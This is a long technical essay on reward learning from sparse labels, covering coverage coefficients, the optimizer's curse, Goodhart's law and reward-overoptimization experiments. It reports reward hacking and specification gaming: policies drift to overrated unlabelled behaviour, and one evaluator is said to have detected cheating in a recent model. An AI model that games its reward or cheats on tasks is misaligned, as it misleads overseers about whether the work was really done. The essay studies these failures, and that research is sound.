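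The theorem doesn't apply to trajectory comparisons, because people see where the robot ended up and can prefer the bay to the stairs. But a reward that fits those comparisons can still fail when the discount factor changes. Shaping the warehouse reward with $\Phi = -5$ for the corridor gives −4.5 for entering it and 15 for reaching the bay. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the corridor's return is still 9. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the same rewards return 3, less than the lobby's 4, although the corridor returns 5 under the true reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and find that the ambiguity in the standard kinds of demonstration data reaches the maximum after any change in the transition probabilities, however small. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the robot's actions don't affect where it goes.

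Data from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that if demonstrators mix some randomness into their actions in a known way, the reward can be recovered up to a constant from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that no number of experts fully identifies the reward when the environment has exogenous variables, which are parts of the situation that the demonstrator's actions don't influence, such as the weather. The recovered reward may still be good enough to train a policy for another environment.

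### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

These results all assume that the learning algorithm has the right model of how people choose, which is never quite true. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that they don't.

Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the learned reward leads to the wrong optimal policy. One standard model, the Boltzmann-rational model, assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. With this model, the learned reward still leads to the right optimal policy for almost any pattern of real behavior, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen and the optimal actions are the most likely. If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how noisy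 the demonstrator is. A model that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no error at all. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model of behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong reward if behaviour in the model changes continuously with the reward. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof relies on people with almost no preference between the options. Someone who values one option 0.001 more than another chooses it about 50.03% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it about 49.98% of the time, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and suggest ruling them out with a minimum size.

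### The coverage coefficient

With few labeled examples, the learned reward can be wrong about places the robot can easily reach. These errors matter more for a policy that often visits places with few labels.

Let $e(s,a)$ be the size of the error in the learned reward, let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the share of the labelled data at that state and action, and let $\mu_\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure, as before. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

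$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}.$$

The policy's average error is then

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi\, e \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_D}\,\mu_D\, e \;\le\; C_\pi \sum_{s,a} \mu_D\, e.$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $\mu_D$, and the second replaces each ratio with the largest one. So a policy's expected reward error is at most the coverage coefficient times the average error on the data.

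Suppose a region holds 0.1% of the data, and the learned reward is off by 10 there and exact everywhere else. The region adds $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$ to the average error. A policy that spends all its time there has an average error of 10 and a coverage coefficient of at least $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. If the data within the region are distributed like the policy's visits, the coefficient is exactly 1,000 and the bound equals the policy's error of 10. If the region holds no data, the coefficient is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error.

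The bound is often loose because it must hold even when all of the error is in the worst place. If the learned reward is also off by 0.05 everywhere else, the average error on the data rises to about 0.06 and the bound to about 60, but the policy's actual error is still 10.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, when learning from a fixed dataset, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient if that coefficient is finite. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the policy that collected the data. Covering the optimal policy is enough only for algorithms that use pessimistic estimates where the data leave uncertainty. An algorithm that simply maximizes the learned reward also needs coverage of whatever policy it ends up with, which nobody knows in advance.

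Comparisons of whole runs make coverage harder still. Suppose the labelled runs choose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step the ratio is only 2, but the new policy's exact run appears in the data with probability $1/2^{20}$, so the ratio for whole runs is about a million. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that good coverage at each step isn't sufficient when labels compare whole runs. In the worst case, the learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy doesn't shrink as the data grow, even if the true reward is a plain sum over steps.

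Language models produce long runs of words, so their probability ratios can get very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites training by Bai and colleagues in which the trained model was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely as the starting model to produce a given answer. The paper concludes that the coverage coefficient is probably extremely large in practice. But an answer with a ratio of $e^{25}$ might look quite ordinary, since a model can reach that ratio by making each word of a 250-word answer about 10.5% likelier. The figure also compares the trained model with the starting model rather than with the labelled data.

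### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a learned reward on labelled examples held out of training. These normally come from the same source as the training labels, so they also weight places by $\mu_D$. A success classifier that is wrong throughout the 0.1% region and right everywhere else scores 99.9% on average. With 500 test examples, there is a 61% chance that none comes from the region and the classifier scores 100%.

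*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that chatbot training uses the reward model only on outputs sampled from the current policy, whereas benchmarks contain outputs from other sources. If the two sets of outputs differ a lot, accuracy measured on a benchmark may be misleading. Accuracy also measures only whether the reward model ranks two outputs correctly, so an accurate model can still misjudge how much better one output is than the other, as with the gamble between 10 and 0.

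Experiments also support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and models with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed differently. In a small example from *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022), a reward model trained on 100 human preferences overfitted and gave high reward for moving down near the starting position, so the policy learned to just move down. With 200 preferences, an ordinary reward model and one that also used preferences inferred from the human ones both had a test accuracy of about 0.89, but the second produced a better policy.

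### Whether a simple reward class extends coverage

A good objection to this argument is that the coverage coefficient ignores similarity. Taken literally, it is infinite for an unlabelled delivery route, even if that route differs from a labelled one by a single turn. Real reward models generalise, and if the true reward has a simple form, a few labels may be enough to determine it everywhere.

Suppose the reward for a route is $\theta_1 \times$ (minutes saved) $+\;\theta_2 \times$ (noise). There are only two numbers to learn, even if there are a million routes. Labels on a few dozen routes could determine both, and then the reward is right even on streets nobody has driven. Zhan and colleagues' version of the coefficient takes this into account by measuring how large the policy's error can be, relative to the typical error on the data, for any reward in the class under consideration. If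 the class contains every possible function, the coefficient is the square root of the ratio for whole runs, because they use squared error on the data. For a class of linear rewards, it can be much smaller.

The reply works only if the labelled pairs differ in every feature that matters. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs of routes, of which 999 differ only in the minutes saved and one differs only in noise, by one unit. If the true weight on noise, $\theta_2$, is −1, the usual comparison formula predicts that people prefer the quieter route 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the only label about noise favours the noisier route. If that happens, the fitted reward favours noise as strongly as the method allows, and the policy is trained to choose the noisiest route in the city. Another million pairs that differ only in minutes wouldn't correct the error, because they contain no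 information about noise.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that for linear rewards the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, but only in a norm that weights each direction by how much the labelled pairs vary along it. In the example, an error of 10 in $\theta_2$ adds just 0.1 to the squared norm, because only one pair in a thousand would reveal it. They also prove that in some cases the policy that maximizes the fitted reward stays at least 0.1 below the optimum on average for every $n > 1$, while a more cautious method approaches the optimum as the data grow. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports more favourable results for policies that skip this caution, which need less computation, but its analysis of fixed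 datasets also relies on a coverage coefficient.

The real reward must also have the simple form that the method assumes. Zhu and colleagues assume that it is linear in known features, which for a language model are usually the outputs of its next-to-last layer. Suppose a warehouse robot drops its box at the start and drives to the bay without it. A reward that is linear in the robot's position can't take the missing box into account. More labels would give very precise estimates of the weights on position, but arriving without the box would still score as well as delivering it.

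## Why the best-scoring behaviour tends to be unlabelled behaviour

In the delivery example, the best covered route is worth 1 and scores about 1.0, and the next-highest covered route scores about 0.75. Each of the 900 uncovered routes is worth 0, so its score is entirely error, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 900 such errors is about 3.2 on average. Training picks the route with the highest score, so the robot takes an uncovered route that is worth 0.

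This result is almost certain, because about 16% of draws from that distribution exceed 1, so roughly 143 uncovered routes outscore the best covered one. Even with only 10 uncovered routes, the largest error averages about 1.5, and the robot picks an uncovered route about 82% of the time. With four, it does so about half the time.

Labelling the covered routes more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the best of them would still score about 1.0 even if their errors shrank from 0.1 to 0.01.

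### How fast the largest error grows

For $n$ normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error $M$ is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The proof is short. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tM}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX_i}\right] = n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because $e^{tM}$ is one of the terms in the sum and the other terms are positive. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln n / t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

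| Uncovered routes | Average largest error ($\sigma = 1$, independent errors) | Upper limit $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 900 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Increasing the number of routes from 900 to a million raises the largest error by only about half, whereas doubling $\sigma$ doubles it. So the largest error depends more on the typical size of the errors than on the number of routes.

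This slow growth depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If the chance of an error above $x$ instead fell only as $1/x^3$, the largest error would grow roughly as the cube root of $n$, so a thousand times as many routes would make it ten times as large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing a measure too hard is merely useless for the true goal or harms it. Long tails make harm more likely, but nobody knows in general how heavy the tails of a neural reward's errors are where there are no labels.

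Shared errors weaken the effect. If the 900 routes fall into ten families and all the routes in a family have the same error, there are only ten independent errors, and the robot is back to picking an uncovered route 82% of the time. If all 900 share a single error, that figure drops to 16%. Real routes share errors because they share streets. If a trip is 20 blocks long, with a choice of two streets on each block, there are about a million possible routes. If each street has its own error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring route uses the street with the larger error on every block, for a total error of about 11. If the routes' errors had the same spread but were independent, the largest would be about 22.

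Giving unfamiliar behaviour a low score also weakens the effect. If the specification subtracts 4 from the score of every uncovered route, the robot picks one only about 0.03% of the time. AutoSpec's shrunken target has a similar effect. In a city with some good unlabelled routes, either approach would make the robot miss those too.

Finally, a score does no harm if the robot can't collect it, as with the locked cellar in the warehouse.

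### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They consider a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They assume each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would equal the option's true value on average. The errors don't need to be normal or independent.

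Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in one line. Write $V_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $v_i$ for its true value. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the truly best one. Then

$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_c - v_b \;\ge\; V_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as valuable as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and the person should expect disappointment.

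The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. For three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.85 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.54 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$. The original paper gave only 0.22 at $\Delta = 1$ because of a mistake in its simulation, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

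A person can be disappointed by an option without having chosen badly. With three equally good options, the person overestimates the chosen one by 0.85 but loses nothing by choosing it. If every route in the delivery example had an error of 0.1, the highest score among uncovered routes would be about 0.3, and the robot would take the best route. The robot chooses badly because the errors are ten times larger where there are no labels, so the highest scores come from where scores are least informative.

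The assumption that the estimates are unbiased is also optimistic. Christian and colleagues found that pretraining can raise a network's scores for a whole family of answers. This bias adds to any effect of selecting the highest-scoring answer.

### Extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) examines what happens when someone selects states by a proxy score instead of the true goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with a goal once people optimize for the measure. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise, which is essentially the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the score relates to the goal differently than people had observed. Both can happen without an opponent or any change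 to how the world works.

Extremal Goodhart doesn't require random error either. Suppose the true value of a delivery robot's speed $v$, in metres per second, is $v - 0.1v^2$, because faster delivery is good but accidents get worse with speed. The labels are exact and cover speeds from 0 to 1, where the line $0.9v + 0.017$ fits the curve to within 0.02. If training then picks the speed that scores highest on this line, it picks the robot's limit of 20. The line gives that speed a score of about 18, but its true value is −20.

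In this example, optimization raises the true value until the robot reaches 5 metres per second, and the robot still does better than standing still at speeds up to 10 metres per second. A designer who watched only the early part of training would see the score and the true value rise together. The score would also fit held-out labels at speeds below 1 metre per second almost perfectly.

Here the model is too simple for the whole range, a problem Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They also describe a change of regime, where the learned relationship holds in the observed region but a different one applies elsewhere. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it can withstand.

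*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. The delivery example resembles regressional Goodhart in that its errors are pure noise. It also resembles extremal Goodhart, because the noise is much larger outside the covered region and selecting for high scores therefore takes the robot there.

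### Objectives that omit something people care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how a systematic error can do damage when an objective leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually leaves less for the others, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. They also assume complete optimization, so the robot eventually gets as close as possible to its objective's maximum value.

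If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the robot's objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement can raise the total to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. Moving more resources the same way lowers the total but still raises the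 objective. If no attribute can fall below 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

The floor keeps the loss modest here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility falls below any chosen level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, provided that utility can't stay above a fixed level while some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity. They show that this condition is also necessary.

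A reward learned from examples can omit an attribute because the examples never varied it. That nearly happened with the 1,000 pairs of delivery routes, only one of which differed in noise. Whether the theorem then applies depends on whether speed and quietness trade off against each other. If faster routes are also quieter, optimizing for speed may reduce noise too. Real training also stops well short of complete optimization. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

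### How reinforcement learning reaches an overrated route

All these arguments assume that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to find it by trying different behaviours, and it tries some far more often than others.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which behaviour gains probability under policy gradient, the main family of algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning. Their policy keeps a number called a logit for each possible output $y$, and the output's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that number. In the simplest case, where different outputs have no features in common, the logit changes at the rate

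$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $V$ is the policy's current average score. So an output gains when it scores above average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often.

Suppose a delivery robot starts with 100 routes and takes each in 1% of its runs. Ninety-seven are ordinary covered routes that each score 0.5, and the average score over all 100 is 0.517.

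| Route | True value | Score | Score minus average | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary covered (each of 97) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.017 | −0.0002 |
| Best covered | 1 | 1.0 | 0.483 | 0.005 |
| Overrated, unlabelled | 0 | 3.2 | 2.683 | 0.027 |
| Underrated, unlabelled | 2 | −1.0 | −1.517 | −0.015 |

The robot happens to take the overrated route about once in 100 runs. Each time, the route scores far above average, and the update makes the robot more likely to take it again. At the start, the route's logit rises more than five times as fast as that of the best covered route, and it rises faster as the route's probability $\pi(y)$ grows.

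The average score also rises. Once the robot takes the overrated route in about 18% of its runs, the average passes 1.0, and even the best labelled route scores below average. Further updates then make the robot less likely to take the best labelled route, while its reported score keeps rising.

The labelled data don't change as the policy trains. If one label in 1,000 came from near the overrated route, the ratio behind the coverage coefficient rises from 10 to 900 by the time the robot takes that route in 90% of its runs. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, which is where the policy learns to go.

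A policy has to find a wrongly rewarded behaviour before training can reinforce it. Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors on outputs with a low enough starting probability barely affect training for a limited time. But the longer the training, the lower that probability must be, and it shrinks exponentially. With features of length 1 and the largest possible error, keeping the final policy within 1% of the one the true reward would have produced requires a starting probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below about one in 50 billion for two. The guarantee covers the worst case, so errors on likelier outputs may well be harmless in practice, but it provides little assurance for long training runs.

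When outputs share features, changing the probability of one also changes the probability of similar ones. The robot might learn to prefer a slightly overrated route near the edge of the covered region, then try similar routes outside that region more often, and eventually reach one it would almost never have tried at the start.

An error can also do harm without producing the highest score. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can keep producing an output with a middling score for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that met two constraints, one of which it already met much more often than the other. A reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while a reward of 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise could lead it to learn both.

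Unlike this experiment, the proofs assume simplified policies with a single input and exact updates. Real training estimates its updates from samples, so it may never sample a rare overrated output.

### Why underrated behaviour stays hidden

The unlabelled route worth 2 in the table is twice as good as the best covered route, but it scores −1, so the robot soon stops taking it. Although about half of the 900 errors in the original example are negative, training leads the robot only to routes with positive errors.

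This makes refinement one-sided. People who inspect a trained policy can see and correct behaviour that the specification overrates, but they don't see behaviour that it underrates, because the policy no longer does it. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern when people label fresh runs from the policy. Features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data, while features with underestimated rewards disappear. A designer could go through many rounds of correction and conclude that the specification's only fault is overrating some behaviour.

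Shang and colleagues class most underrating by a reward model as benign, because an output that scores below the policy's starting average generally gains no probability. Underrating can even help by keeping the policy away from mediocre behaviour. They make an exception for underrating the best output, an error that matters most when the labels cover only a small part of the possible behaviour. They also tested an accuracy measure that ignores ranking mistakes in which every wrongly favoured output scored below the policy's average. This measure was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would train the best language model, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

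Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that over-optimistic rewards account for most of the examples of gaming that Krakovna and colleagues collected. That may partly be because such cases are easier to notice. A burning boat circling a lagoon is memorable, but a boat that finishes the race by a mediocre route because the score undervalues a better one looks like a success.

### Two sources of specification gaming

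Recent models still game their tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same software framework. We can't tell from this result whether sparse labels were the cause.

A policy can game its specification by exploiting cases that the human examples left unsettled, or cases that they covered but got wrong because a person made a mistake or gave something the wrong weight. We can tell which happened by working out the correct label for the exploited behaviour. That label will contradict the existing labels if the examples were wrong, and only add to them if the case was unsettled.

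| Exploited behaviour | What people had already said | Effect of a correct label | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes an overrated, uncovered route | Nothing about similar routes | Adds | Label that route |
| Simulated hand hovers in front of an object | Judges marked hovering as grasping | Contradicts | Show the judges another camera angle |
| Robot makes more deliveries by driving recklessly | The designer set a collision at −5 and a delivery at +1 | Contradicts | Change the weights |
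| Robot reaches the bay without its box | Arrivals with the box are successes | Adds for a person, but contradicts if the specification records only position | Record where the box is |

The reckless robot might make ten deliveries with one collision and earn 5, while a careful one makes four deliveries and earns 4. Deliveries and collisions are both familiar events, and the designer has specified how many deliveries make up for a collision, so the written weight counts as a label in this test. If the owner prefers the careful robot, that weight was wrong, and adding labels for strange behaviour wouldn't correct it.

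A person can see that an arrival without the box differs from anything in the labelled data, but a classifier that receives only the robot's coordinates gets the same input whether or not the box is there, even though the two arrivals have opposite labels.

The CoastRunners boat is a borderline case. Nobody had labelled any runs, so a label ranking circling below finishing would only add to the specification. But if the game's designers had deliberately weighed points for hitting targets against finishing the race, the label would contradict their choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this kind of looping to people misjudging how small rewards add up over time.

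Their repair method also sorts comparisons by whether they agree with or contradict the handwritten reward. This test compares the new label with the specification rather than with earlier labels. Both kinds of gaming produce a contradiction, because in both cases the specification has scored bad behaviour too highly.

One contradictory label is weak evidence when people make random mistakes. The single comparison about noise in the earlier route example might have favoured the noisier route by chance. A correct label would then contradict it, but the problem would still be a lack of labels, and a few dozen more comparisons about noise would probably fix it. More labels would not have helped with the simulated hand, because the judges would have made the same mistake on another thousand images from the same camera.

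## Experiments in which trained policies left the labelled region

The delivery example used invented numbers, so it was easy to see that the robot had left the covered region and that this caused the harm. In a real experiment, a falling true score shows that training did harm, but to attribute that harm to unlabelled behaviour, researchers also have to measure how far the policy moved from the labelled examples, which few have done.

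### Labels gathered only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports a simple version of the test. The system showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. It fitted a reward to their answers while training a policy on that reward, and it kept drawing new clips from the current policy. In one variant, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program using the task's true reward made the comparisons in place of people, 5,500 for each Atari game and 700 for each simulated robot, so mistaken labels can't explain the result.

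The policies trained on early labels alone did poorly on the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same rally could repeat forever. One plausible reason is that an untrained Pong player loses most points and wins very few, so a reward fitted to clips of its play would reliably penalize losing a point but give little credit for winning one.

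This failure is closely relevant to refinement from few examples, because the labels were correct but were collected before the behaviour they were used to judge. 5,500 labels is a lot for a refinement, though each covered only a second or two of play. Christiano and colleagues attributed the failure to a change in which states the policy visits. They didn't measure that change, so we can only infer how far the policy moved from the labelled clips. The timing of the labels clearly mattered, however, since 700 comparisons spread over training were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on all the simulated robot tasks.

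### Frozen rewards and fresh policies

Even labels collected throughout training mostly cover the behaviour of one particular policy. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took reward models from their most successful runs on nine games, where the full schedule called for 6,800 comparisons. They froze each model and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

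In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained alongside the reward model. The new agents' learned reward rose dramatically while their game score plummeted. The researchers reported no such collapse in the other six games, and they found persistent gaming of the reward model only when they had frozen the feedback. They didn't measure how much the new agents' play differed from the labelled clips.

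McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, investigated why a learned reward can fail when used to train a new policy. They first tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons and varied only how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling. For each setting, they learned ten rewards, trained five fresh policies on each, and scored those policies on the true reward. When the first policy trained longer between rounds, it did better but the fresh policies did worse.

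The labelled clips may explain this result. With 8 million training steps, most clips showed the robot already running well, while with 1 million they covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a fresh policy, which starts with random movements, needs a reward that distinguishes bad running from slightly less bad running, and that a dataset full of good running provides little information about that difference. Their evidence is the spread of true rewards in the labelled clips, and they didn't measure how far the fresh policies' states were from those clips.

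A second task gives a more direct view because its grid was small enough for the researchers to plot the learned reward in every cell. A wall with a narrow gap divides the 20-by-20 grid, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. The first policy mostly stayed inside, so few of the 2,500 comparisons covered the outside, and the plot showed spuriously high values there. Some fresh policies did substantially better than the first policy, but almost as many did substantially worse, with a true return near zero.

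*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found a similar error in another gridworld. A reward fitted to an expert's moves matched the true reward closely on those moves but gave significantly different values outside them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later got more encouraging results when they trained new policies on their repaired rewards. These policies stayed near-optimal in three simulated tasks, although performance on the blood-glucose task worsened with much longer training.

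### Proxy and gold scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces what happens as optimization increases, whereas the preceding experiments compare policies at the end of training. In place of people, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

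They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the gold score $R$ closely followed

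$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers and a score of 0 is the starting policy's average.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or $D = 4$. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this means choosing from about 150 answers. Losing the whole gain would require $D = 16$, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its extrapolation up to $n = 60{,}000$.

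More labels generally gave higher gold scores and less decline. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the labels. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much data helped substantially. Larger proxy models were also less prone to overoptimization, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as model size increased. These experiments are less directly relevant to refinement from a few dozen labels, because the proxies had barely learned anything with so little data.

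Regressional Goodhart alone wouldn't explain the decline in gold score if the gold scores and the noise were independent and normally distributed, because selecting for a high proxy score would then still raise the gold score on average. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would add an average of half a point of gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore expect most of the decline to come from extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data, but they didn't test this separately.

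Gao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy, not from the labelled answers. The two may be close if the labelled answers came from a similar policy, but even then KL divergence is a poor measure of how unusual a policy's answers are. Best-of-$n$ only picks answers that the starting policy produced, and makes each at most $n$ times as likely. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a policy raise its divergence without affecting either score.

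Later work reproduced the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the independent score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained proxies on labels from another gold model and found that gaming was more apparent with less training data and with noisy labels. In some cases, the gold score fell from the start. Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, so nobody can yet work out from their results how many labels a given amount of optimization needs.

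### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, without using labels, for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the policies on a true reward they had also written.

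For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of these cases, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, only the larger networks blocked the highway on-ramp. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omitted the political consequences of restrictions, larger networks imposed them earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept hospital use low, but the true reward penalised the political consequences of acting so early.

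Kinds of capability other than network size also affected the true reward. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy reward roughly unchanged. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no clear harm, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

Pan and colleagues' results are limited evidence about sparse labels, and they don't prove that larger models are better at finding gaps between labels. As with the reckless delivery robot, a policy can exploit a wrong weight without doing anything unfamiliar. Gao and colleagues, who used a learned reward, unlike Pan and colleagues, found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, although they compared only those two sizes.

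One of their measurements does apply to learned rewards. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward twice, over runs from early in training and over runs from the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy, but in most cases it remained strongly positive even where training did harm. Training on a proxy can therefore do harm even when the proxy agrees with the true objective on most of what a policy does.

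### Reward models for robots

By 2026, several research groups had optimized robot policies against general-purpose reward models. Developers train these models on large collections of robot data, so labels aren't scarce overall, but they can be scarce for the distinctions that a new task requires.

The clearest example is the CriticHack drawer experiments, in which Luo and colleagues found that a learned reward increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The reward model, Robometer, looked accurate on the starting policy's runs, where it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures made little progress and scored low.

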